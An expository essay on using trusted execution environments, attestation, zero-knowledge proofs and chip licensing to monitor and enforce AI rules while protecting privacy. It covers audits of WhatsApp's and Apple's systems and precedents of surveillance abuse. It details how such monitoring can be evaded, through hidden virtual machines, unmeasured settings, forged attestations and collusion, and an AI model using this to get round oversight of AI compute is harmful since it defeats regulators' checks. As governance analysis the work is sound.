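A trusted execution environment (TEE) works like an information barrier for general computing. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how regulators might use one. She wrote the essay on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on AI development. A message reaches a TEE in the following steps.

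1. The processor isolates a region of memory from the operator's other software. In recent systems the region holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.
2. The processor encrypts anything it sends from this region to the memory chips. The encryption key stays inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software by computing a hash of it. Changing a single character of the software would produce a completely different hash.
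4. The processor signs the measurement with a key unique to that chip, together with a random number from the user's device. The number proves that the reply is fresh, and a certificate from the chip's manufacturer proves that the key belongs to a genuine chip. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The user's device compares the measurement with a list of approved versions. If it finds a match, it encrypts the message so that only that TEE can read it.

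An AI company can do the same with its model by withholding the decryption key until it has checked the attestation. The check has to come first because otherwise the server would hold data before anyone outside knew what software it was running.

A TEE protects data only while the data is inside it. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal assistant program in a TEE at Amazon. Amazon can't read the program's data, but the program sends its questions to Claude, so Anthropic receives them even though the hardware works as intended.

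### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

Users of a TEE have to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof replaces most of that trust with mathematics. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that their colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red.

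An AI company can use a longer mathematical version of this exchange. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without disclosing it. It can then prove that a particular answer came from that model, or that a safety filter examined a message, without revealing the model or the message.

These proofs are expensive. Gloria Z says that proving which model produced an output slows the process by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported that they could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Running such a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a text of 2,048 tokens takes

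2 × 13 × 10^9 × 2,048 ≈ 5 × 10^13 operations.

An NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, can do that in about half a second, so the proof takes up to about 2,000 times as long as the work it proves. Newer methods may be faster, but the gap would have to be far smaller before a large provider could prove every answer.

The provider could instead commit cryptographically to all its conversations and let an auditor choose one in 10,000 at random for it to prove. At the 2024 cost, this would add about 20% to its computing bill. The sample would quickly expose a provider that skipped its safety filter half the time. Sampling would do little to protect a dissident, because a provider that mishandled one of her conversations would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being asked to prove that one.

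Simpler statements take much less computation to prove. For example, Gloria Z suggests that an identity checker could let users prove they are old enough for a service without revealing who they are. For AI models, she reports that researchers seem to agree that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are more practical than fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it.

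### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) named the aim these methods share "structured transparency", which means letting people learn what they need from data for an agreed purpose without letting them learn or do anything else with it. The table applies the framework's five parts to a warhead inspection and to a chatbot.

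| Part | Warhead inspection | Chatbot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Input privacy:** nobody sees the raw data | The barrier hides the radiation measurement | A TEE hides the conversation |
| **Output privacy:** the answer does not give away the data | Inspectors see one light | Only a total or a yes or no leaves the TEE |
| **Input verification:** the data are genuine | The measurement comes from the object in the container | Every conversation passes through the filter |
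| **Output verification:** the answer comes from the agreed process | No hidden switch controls the light | The attestation matches an approved version |
| **Flow governance:** no one can change the arrangement alone | Both countries approve the design | Several parties approve each update |

Input privacy removes the information a careless design would reveal beyond the answer, which is the term I(S;Y | f(X)) in the working test. Output privacy concerns what the answer itself reveals, and limiting that usually requires asking a narrower question. Flow governance determines who can take the conversion steps. Cryptography can't settle that alone, because people have to decide whose approval an update needs.

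### Enforcing rules without reading conversations

Gloria Z considers mass surveillance in the name of AI safety one of the worst ways AI governance could fail. She proposes that regulators regulate the software that handles conversations rather than the conversations themselves. Every request would have to pass through access checks, safety filters and logging, all inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

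Suppose a user asks for help making a weapon. A misuse classifier inside the TEE flags the request and passes it to another private AI system, which decides what to do under its own published rules. The log records how much computation the request used but not its content. An auditor reads the code and checks the attestations to confirm that this code is running, without seeing any conversations. A separate service can check whether the user is allowed to use the model, so nobody has to link the user's name to the request.

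Part of this already exists. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which some models classify the text they receive. Meta designed it so that its staff cannot learn the results, even by watching how much data passes between the models.

If the software inside a TEE never releases a conversation, no one outside can act on it, which is also the drawback of a filter that blocks without logging. If the software can send conversations to the police under certain rules, a new rule could make it send political ones. Putting the rules in attested code, rather than leaving the decision to employees, does let outsiders notice when the rules change.

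#### Auditing a government

Gloria Z also suggests auditing governments this way, to verify that they aren't misusing AI for surveillance. For example, a tax agency might use a model to find errors in tax returns. An outside auditor could check that the agency's software accepts only tax returns, produces only a list of likely errors, and has no function for searching returns for donations to opposition groups. The auditor would not have to see anyone's return.

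This would be a valuable reversal, since most monitoring tools give the state information about other people. But the government would have to agree to the audit, or a court would have to order it. An attestation also covers only one machine, so it can't show that the agency doesn't keep a copy of the same returns on another computer. The method is better at proving that a declared system stays within its limits than at proving that a government conducts no surveillance.

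### Private AI at Apple and WhatsApp

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers delete a user's data after answering, and even Apple's administrators can't see it. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote access that would let staff inspect them during a failure. A phone sends its request only to servers whose measured software appears in a public log.

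Apple promised to publish the software for every production version within 90 days of logging it, but only part of the source code. Researchers can examine the finished programs, though most of them are harder to understand than their source code.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, the first time it had run outside Apple's own. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the extension combines security features from NVIDIA's chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software and keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware involved. It also says the protections would be phased in over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

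WhatsApp's Private Processing lets users ask an AI model to summarise messages that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't normally read. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s. Two other internet companies are involved: Cloudflare keeps the log of software versions, and Fastly relays users' requests so that Meta doesn't see where they came from.

Meta makes the programs available to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's text. Researchers can see from the log that a prompt has changed but can't see its new wording. This matters for monitoring because a company could put a reasoning model's scanning policy in a private prompt.

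Some data also leave WhatsApp's TEE by design. If a question needs current information, the model can send up to five search queries of 100 characters each to Meta's ordinary servers in readable form. Meta does not attach the user's identity to them, but 500 characters are enough to include a name, a city and an illness. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off.

#### What the auditors found

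Meta hired two security companies to look for flaws before launch, and both published their results. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

| Weakness | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Some settings were outside the measurement | Altered software could run under a valid attestation |
| Attestations had no proof of freshness | Someone who broke into one machine could reuse its attestation |
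| The system trusted reported version numbers | Outdated firmware with known flaws could pass as current |
| Attestations were not tied to Meta's own machines | A genuine chip in someone else's hands could pass the check |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the software | Researchers could not confirm that they had examined the version in use |

Settings outside the measurement are especially relevant to repression. An insider could have used them to add a program that copied messages, and users' phones would still have reported no problem. Converting the system to repressive use would have required only a change of settings, though users had good reason to think it would require new software.

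Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were of low severity or informational. It concludes that the flaws lay in the implementation, not in the basic idea of a TEE, but that other companies would probably make similar mistakes.

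The security company NCC Group did the other audit. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reported 21 findings from 115 person-days of work, and Meta fixed 16 of those findings. The auditors found no way in the source code to use people's messages for another purpose. This is purpose limitation enforced by software, which is stronger than a promise in a privacy policy. However, the auditors had access to code that the public can't see, and they examined it while Meta was still changing it. Users therefore have to trust that Meta hasn't added anything harmful to the parts that remain closed.

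### What an attestation cannot prove

An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is benign. A Chinese provider could put its political filters inside a TEE and attest to them honestly. The software could then suspend users for repeatedly criticising the government, without anyone reading their conversations.

The method also moves trust to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who controls AMD's, Intel's or NVIDIA's signing keys could, in principle, produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. Meta says its design does not try to defend against collusion with its hardware suppliers. Apple's Google system goes further by requiring at least two independent suppliers to vouch for components that could leak users' data if compromised.

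If each of two suppliers had a 1% chance of being compromised, and the risks were independent, the chance of both being compromised would be 1 in 10,000. This calculation applies better to attacks by thieves than to attacks by a state, because NVIDIA, Intel and Google are all American companies, and one government could try to order them all to cooperate.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is difficult to audit. Projects such as OpenTitan publish the designs of security chips, which makes hidden functions easier to find. But an outsider would still need a way to check that the factory followed the design.

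Cameras and locked cages in a commercial data centre help deter dishonest employees from tampering with the machines, but they don't protect against tampering by the data centre's owner, which could happen under an AI treaty or in a police state. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in detail before sealing each one, and an independent observer watches later checks in the data centre.

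### The accounting gap

Even a perfect attestation describes only the virtual machine that produced it. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware without a safety filter, and neither would have any information about the other. A data centre could therefore produce perfect attestations for nearly all its work and conceal the rest.

Gloria Z works out how much this could matter with a data centre of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of the capacity, it has the equivalent of 100 chips, or 10^17 operations per second. A treaty drafted at MIRI sets a strict threshold of 10^24 operations. The operator would reach it in

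10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. This assumes that the chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 40%, it would take about 290 days.

To keep the operator below the threshold for a year at full speed, inspectors would have to limit the hidden share to about 0.3%, or 32 chips. They would struggle to do this with power meters alone. Ten thousand H100s can draw about 7 megawatts, and 100 of them about 70 kilowatts, so a meter with a 2% error could miss the hidden work.

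Inspectors could combine several checks. They could ask a chip to perform a quick calculation using a declared model, which it could finish in time only if the model was already in its memory. They could also choose declared jobs at random and repeat them inside another TEE, so that nobody had to read the data. If 1% of the declared jobs were inventions to cover hidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

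1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Even with a TEE, the provider would have to keep the original inputs until the inspection.

More detailed measurements could narrow the gap but would weaken privacy. Processors have performance counters that record what kinds of operation they carry out, which could help inspectors compare a chip's activity with its declared work. Researchers have shown that these counters can also reveal secrets inside a TEE. NVIDIA's private computing mode therefore blocks outside access to them, according to Meta, although WhatsApp's system still reports cruder figures such as utilisation and power use. A verifier who needs to account for every chip would have reason to ask for the measurements that the privacy mode hides.

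### The objection that private monitoring leads to intrusive monitoring

Some critics oppose even well-protected monitoring systems, arguing that building monitoring that protects privacy makes intrusive monitoring easier to build. The difficult and expensive part of either is getting every AI company to pass every request through a compulsory filter. Once a law has achieved that, a later government could remove the privacy protections with a software update.

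The critics also expect politics to favour intrusion. People who want to protect children online may sincerely support an age check that reveals nothing else. But their allies may include agencies that want names and browsing histories, and those agencies will remain after the law passes. Trusted hardware also has a mixed record, since companies have used it to enforce copy protection and to control which programs people can run on their own devices.

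How persuasive this is depends on what the new system replaces. Most chatbot providers can already read their users' conversations, so moving those conversations into a TEE removes that ability. But Meta previously had no server that could process the text of WhatsApp messages. A private AI service creates one, and a later change to its software could expose those messages. A compulsory filter for AI models that people run on their own computers would create an even larger new capacity for monitoring.

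Supporters of private monitoring have three main replies.

#### Public logs

Apple and WhatsApp make phones refuse any server whose software is missing from a public log. An operator adding surveillance to the server would have to record the new version in that log, where outsiders could see it, which makes a secret change much riskier.

However, the log entry is only a hash, so it shows that something has changed but not what. Apple has up to 90 days to publish the software, so a new version could run for almost that long before researchers could examine it. Whoever keeps the log must also be honest. Cloudflare maintains WhatsApp's log as a simple list, without the tree of linked hashes that lets outsiders check whether someone has altered old entries. Trail of Bits noted this reliance on a single honest party but rated it informational.

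#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone can turn the source code into the same program, bit for bit. Researchers can then read the code, build the program and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. Any surveillance function would have to appear in code that people can read.

Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducibility in WhatsApp's system as a high-severity problem. Meta has made progress, but Trail of Bits says full reproducibility remains difficult. Some developers instead use an outside service that builds the program and signs a record of how it did so, but this requires trusting the service. Neither method helps with private prompts and models, because researchers can't read them.

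#### Designs that cannot single out one user

Governments that want to silence critics often start with particular people, so it helps if an operator can't send one person's messages to a compromised server. In Apple's design, an outside company hides the user's network address, and a single-use credential shows the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. Each phone also encrypts its request for only a few servers, chosen by a system that has no information about who is asking. To deliberately read one journalist's requests, Apple would have to compromise the service for many other people.

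Bakos Lang and colleagues judged targeted attacks on WhatsApp users infeasible as long as Meta did not collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare. They noted that these companies have contracts with Meta and not with its users, so the main deterrent to collusion is damage to their reputations. All three companies are American, and a single court order might cover them all. Some WhatsApp features now let a phone connect directly to a server after the anonymous selection, which can reveal the user's network address to Meta.

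The app on the phone could bypass these protections. It decides which servers to trust, and an altered version could send a copy of every message somewhere else. WhatsApp's app is not open source, and Bakos Lang and colleagues say checking its behaviour would take considerable work.

#### Which conversions become harder

| Safeguard | Conversion it affects | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| All settings inside the measurement | A change of setting now needs a new software version | Changing any setting the designers overlooked |
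| Public log | A secret software update becomes visible | An update made openly under a new law |
| Reproducible builds | A hidden function in the software becomes readable | A new instruction in a private prompt |
| No way to single out a user | Targeting one person on the server requires changing the service for many | Collusion between companies, or an altered app |
| Keys from two chipmakers | A forged attestation needs help from both | One government ordering both to cooperate |

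With these safeguards, an operator that wants to spy on one person in secret has to risk a change that affects many users and that outsiders can detect. This protects users substantially in a country where journalists can report the change, courts can block it and users can move to another service. It protects them much less where the government can openly pass the necessary law and require every other service to install the same software.

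## Remote shutdown, licences and other enforcement powers

A system that releases only one bit about a computer protects its owner's privacy well. But if that bit determines whether the computer keeps running, whoever controls the bit can stop a newspaper from operating without reading its files. Similarly, a cloud company needs only an account name to close an account, and it can get the name from a court order, a sanctions list or a minister's phone call.

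Probability makes the working test for enforcement tools more exact. Let V be whether a customer broke the rule, S a sensitive fact about the customer, and A whether the operator cuts the customer off. The operator enforces the rule and nothing else if

P(A | V, S) = P(A | V).

Under this condition, two customers with the same record of compliance have the same chance of losing service, whatever their politics. An operator who decides case by case can violate it by using a list of names to choose whom to cut off. An operator can also meet the condition while enforcing an unjust rule. For example, if the law forbids hosting a banned party's website, an operator who cuts off only offenders meets the condition.

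### Chips that need a licence

A government can't reliably switch off a chip it has lost track of, because the owner can disconnect the chip and block any shutdown signal. Designers therefore make the chip stop by itself unless it regularly receives permission to continue, so the authority can shut it down by not renewing that permission.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential task, such as addition or routing data.

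1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops doing its task.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone turns the chip on. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

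If a licence covers 10^20 operations, an H100 performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would use it up in just under three days. An authoriser who stopped issuing licences would therefore halt every busy chip within three days, without learning what any of them had been computing.

The random number doesn't reveal which chip produced it. But if owners submit the requests, the authoriser knows who is asking and can refuse a particular owner. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which each licence contains the identification number of a single device. This stops owners from copying a licence to other chips, but it also makes it even easier to target one user, because the authoriser can refuse a particular machine.

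Petrie wants to prevent anyone from using the security blocks to obstruct legitimate work, but he leaves open how the authoriser should make its decisions. His design also fixes the authoriser's public key permanently in the circuits, to guard against tampering and mistakes. Whoever holds the matching private key would have power over the chip for as long as the chip worked. A later government could inherit that key.

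*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences as a "pause button" for large AI projects. Renewal could depend on current risks, compliance with safety protocols or "legal status". If "legal status" included an organisation's standing under national law, a banned opposition group could lose the use of its computers through the ordinary renewal process.

### Chips that enforce rules themselves

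*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more versatile device called a flexHEG. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that can examine everything going in or out. This processor could be limited to verifying claims about the chip's work, or it could also block work that broke a rule, such as a training run that exceeded an agreed size.

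A ruleset would generally be the same for every device, so the people who write it couldn't easily single out one user. An authority can withhold a discretionary operating licence from a particular company for conduct the chip can't observe. The ruleset is safer by the formula above, because the chip determines whether the user has broken a rule and nobody chooses whom to punish.

However, a rule that applies to everyone can affect some people much more than others. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that states with enough votes could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one rival. A government could do something similar at home by allowing only models that pass a political test, which would leave its critics without a chatbot willing to help them write a leaflet.

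Chips also can't detect what people intend to do with a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. A regulator who wants to stop only the attackers needs outside information about them, and probably some discretion to act on it.

The flexHEG proposals include several ways to limit these powers:

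- A chip whose licence had expired could still do small-scale or pre-approved work. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. Any mistakes in it would be hard to correct, because owners could refuse the update.
- Chips could check their location anonymously, so that the landmark server couldn't ignore one owner's chips. An authority could get around this by answering only chips that identified themselves.
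- The case could permanently disable a chip if someone broke into it, but the mechanism would be separate from the second processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.
- Rules could become looser but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie note that letting owners decline updates would have this effect, though regulators could not then force owners to fix security flaws or respond to new dangers.

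Petrie and colleagues also want authorities to be able to prove how they have used their discretion. A recipient can prove that a licence exists by showing it, but proving that an authority has not issued one is harder. This is a problem because a repressive authority would act by withholding licences.

### Which powers exist

The table compares the main enforcement tools.

| Tool | What triggers it | Whom it can single out | Status |
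|---|---|---|---|
| Account or cloud suspension | The provider's decision | Any customer | In routine use |
| Refusal to sell chips | The supplier's decision | Any buyer | In use |
| Expiring chip licence | The authoriser does not renew it | Any owner or device the authoriser can recognise | Proposed for AI chips |
| Location lock | The chip can't show that it is in a permitted place | Everyone in an area, or one owner if the chip identifies itself | Proposed |
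| Rules enforced by the chip | The work breaks a rule | No individual directly, but possibly a type of user | Proposed |

Ansari judges that hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) was more optimistic about a simpler version that relies on firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. It estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. If so, a manufacturer could add an off-switch by changing only the software.

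NVIDIA denies that its chips contain kill switches. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which, according to O'Gara and colleagues, requires customers to buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. It shows that licensing works for paying customers, but they have much less reason to attack the mechanism than a smuggler or a hostile state.

US Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that might have prevented chips from starting up in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. The later Chip Security Act does not require a shutdown mechanism.

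Suppliers can already apply slower pressure by refusing new sales. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* relays a CNBC report from November 2026 that NVIDIA had indicated it would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A customer refused new chips would keep its existing ones but fall behind as they aged.

### Special access to telephone networks

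Remote shutdown of AI chips has no track record yet. The closest precedents are systems that give governments special access to communications. Three of them show what can happen to a power built into equipment for official use.

#### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a unit of the Treasury Department so that neither could unlock a call alone. But both were part of the executive branch and answered to the president.

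In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. The scheme had effectively ended by 1996. It failed before it could be widely abused, so it is better evidence of how hard such systems are to design than of how governments would use them.

#### The Athens affair

From about August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of more than 100 people on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. The intruders used lawful-interception functions that Ericsson had built into the network's exchanges. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that Vodafone had not bought the software needed to manage those functions.

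The Greek government disclosed the affair in February 2006. That December, the country's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, but no court has established who was responsible.

#### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telephone companies. In November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

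The White House counted nine affected American carriers by the end of that year. In August 2025 the FBI said the wider campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. CISA had already advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

A remote shutdown would be easier to notice than the secret listening in the Athens and Salt Typhoon cases. The Athens intruders went undetected for about seven months, whereas a data centre's operator would notice almost immediately if its chips stopped. The victim could then complain in public or go to court. But an authority could blame the shutdown on a technical fault or a slow audit, and a newspaper whose computers were shut down before an election might not win its case until after the vote.

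A stolen licence key is also less useful to a spy than a wiretap, because it doesn't reveal anyone's data. Petrie points out that the thief could issue unlimited licences, which would make the off-switch useless. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips that depended on it. He recommends keeping backup copies in different places, which protects against loss but gives thieves more opportunities to steal the key.

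The Athens affair is a closer parallel in one respect, because the intruders used functions that the telephone company was not using. A country might similarly import chips with an inactive off-switch, trusting the manufacturer's promise not to activate it. Aarne and Petrie argue that flexHEGs set up only for verification would give governments no new power to restrict anyone directly. But a software update could allow the same device to enforce rules, unless its designers had prevented that.

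Aarne and Petrie want enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal communication devices, so far fewer people would be under direct control than in a telephone network. Shutting down the chips behind a popular chatbot would still cut off all its users at once, though it would be poorly suited to silencing a single user.

### Two disputes over Microsoft's services

Two cases from 2025 show that neither supporters nor opponents of cloud suspension can claim it always works in their favour.

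In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. A review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

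Microsoft said its reviewers had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. It could therefore enforce a rule against surveillance without watching the people under surveillance. But the suspension covered only some services, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Ansari argues that the main weakness of cloud suspension is that customers can move to another provider or buy their own machines.

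The other case concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The Trump administration sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and switched to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the ICC, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Public accounts do not make clear who disconnected him. The sanctions could have put pressure on both Microsoft and the court, since they restricted Americans from providing him with services. In October 2025 the ICC said it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German alternative.

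A rule that prevented Microsoft from suspending anyone would have protected both Khan's account and Unit 8200's. Governments can also press a supplier to keep serving them, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Customers who can quickly copy their data and change provider have some protection against political suspension, but being able to switch also helps customers who have broken the rules, whether for good or bad reasons.

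### Dividing control among keyholders

Petrie recommends dividing control of the licence key so that several independent parties must cooperate to use it. Suppose there are five keyholders, each with a 0.1 probability of being corrupt. If any three can order a shutdown, misuse requires at least three corrupt keyholders. When the risks are independent, the probability of this is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086,

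or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder.

An expiring licence complicates this because keyholders shut down a chip by refusing to sign a renewal. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. But a single corrupt state could then license a smuggler.

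The table applies the same probabilities to both kinds of misuse. It assumes that honest keyholders always make the right decision and that corrupt keyholders all want the same wrong decision.

| Signatures needed to keep a chip running | Probability of a wrongful shutdown | Probability of a wrongful licence |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 41% |
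| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |

These figures depend heavily on the keyholders being independent of one another. If one government can order all five to comply, they amount to a single keyholder, and a 10% risk that the government is corrupt becomes a 10% risk of misuse. Even a 2% chance of such an order would raise the three-of-five figure from 0.9% to about 2.8%. Clipper had this weakness because one president could have pressured both agencies that were to hold the keys.

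Keyholders in different countries would be harder for one government to control, but would offer less protection to a group that all those governments disliked, such as a stateless separatist movement. Ansari adds that nobody has built a prototype for controlling AI training this way, and that designers still have to decide what happens when a keyholder fails to respond.

### Delay and deadlock

A shared key can be more reliable than a single one if only a moderate number of keyholders have to sign. Suppose each keyholder has an independent 20% chance of being unreachable when a hospital's chips need a new licence. With a single keyholder, renewal would fail 20% of the time. It would fail about 6% of the time if any three of five keyholders could sign, and 67% of the time if all five had to. To deal with network failures, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and arranging other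 ways to deliver them, such as satellite links.

Long licences can delay the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. With a three-day licence, its operator might be able to keep running it for almost three days after the authority decided to stop it. Hourly licences would stop the system sooner, but an hour-long network failure could then shut down the hospital as well.

A state's deliberate refusal to cooperate is harder to plan for than a broken connection. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which all major states must approve new rules and each set of rules expires after, say, three months. If negotiations failed, every chip would lock, so any one state could demand concessions in return for its approval. It would have more leverage if it had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running.

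Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the states extend the existing rules. With only three states, two could still threaten to withhold the extension from the third. Letting any single state grant an extension would remove that threat, but a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. They also consider accepting the veto to ensure that AI development has the consent of every major power. Chips serving existing users could then fall back on the baseline rules while research stopped.

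Cloud providers can suspend an account within minutes, much faster than a group of states can act. One possible compromise is to let a single keyholder order a 24-hour suspension and require three of the five to extend it. That would leave time to deal with a dangerous system, but a corrupt keyholder could still silence a newspaper on election day. The rules would also have to prevent the same keyholder from ordering another suspension the next morning.

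## How administrative systems have been turned to repression

AI-chip tracking is too new to have a record of political abuse, so the best evidence on how administrative systems are turned to repression comes from elsewhere, such as metro cameras, health apps, licence-plate readers and population registers. Officials turned several of these against protesters or minorities, usually without building much that was new.

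### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues traced six systems from the original idea to their current state, in ten stages including public justification, procurement, design, testing, launch, oversight and safeguards. The systems were Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck; the Xinjiang policing platform; Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro; Lavender, which the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza; the licence-plate cameras of the American company Flock Safety; and the vans from which British police scan faces in the street. The researchers used public material such as procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and journalism, and examined most of it in July and August 2025.

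The researchers found the same features enabling repression in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected sharp differences. One was the use of administrative data for policing or political punishment. Another was reliance on safeguards that work only if users cooperate. For example, the Israeli military said its analysts checked Lavender's recommendations against international law, but investigative reports said they spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. Repression did not depend on advanced AI. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected the data, but officials used simple rules to decide whom to detain.

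Sania and colleagues chose only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough public documentation in English. This sample can show how systems become repressive but not how often. Suppose all six linked several databases, as many tax offices and hospitals also do. The sample would show what share of repressive systems link databases, but a regulator deciding whether to link two databases needs to know what share of linked systems become repressive. Calculating that requires a count of the linked systems that never did. The study also left harm-reducing features for later work, so it can't rank safeguards.

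### Moscow's metro cameras

Police were using Sfera's cameras before passengers could pay with them, and what changed later was whom the police looked for. The International Press Institute's report *Russia* says that Sfera was fully operational by September 2020 and that the city described it as a way to find criminals and missing children. Payment by face was still only a plan that month, according to ICT.Moscow's *Moscow subway to deploy facial recognition payment system* (2020). The payment service, Face Pay, opened in October 2021, according to Moscow Transport's *The Face Pay service is fully launched at all Moscow Metro stations* (2021). Sania and colleagues give a different history, describing Sfera as a payment system that the authorities later used against protesters.

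The Moscow metro's system photographs passengers at the gates, compares their faces with a database of pictures and alerts the police to any match. In March 2021 the metro's head of security said the system contained no names and checked only for people on police wanted lists (Moscow Transport, 2021). It had helped police detain about 900 suspects since September 2020. Leaving out names did not protect dissidents, because officers at the gate need only a match. To use the system against protesters, the police had only to change a setting by adding their faces to the list.

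Many of the photographs Russian police used to identify protesters came from ordinary administrative records. OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by a Russian group that monitors repression, found that police compared footage of protests with photographs from passports, including expired ones, and from social cards. Police also used photographs from the internet. IPI reported that they stopped Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist, after the Sfera facial recognition system matched his face to a picture his news outlet had posted.

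The cameras first helped police find people after demonstrations. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* describes a review of more than 2,000 court cases, which showed that the cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police began stopping people before they could protest. In May, Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, held up a peace poster alone in a Moscow square. Police stopped him in the metro a little over a week later, on his way to a protest, and again in June, August and September.

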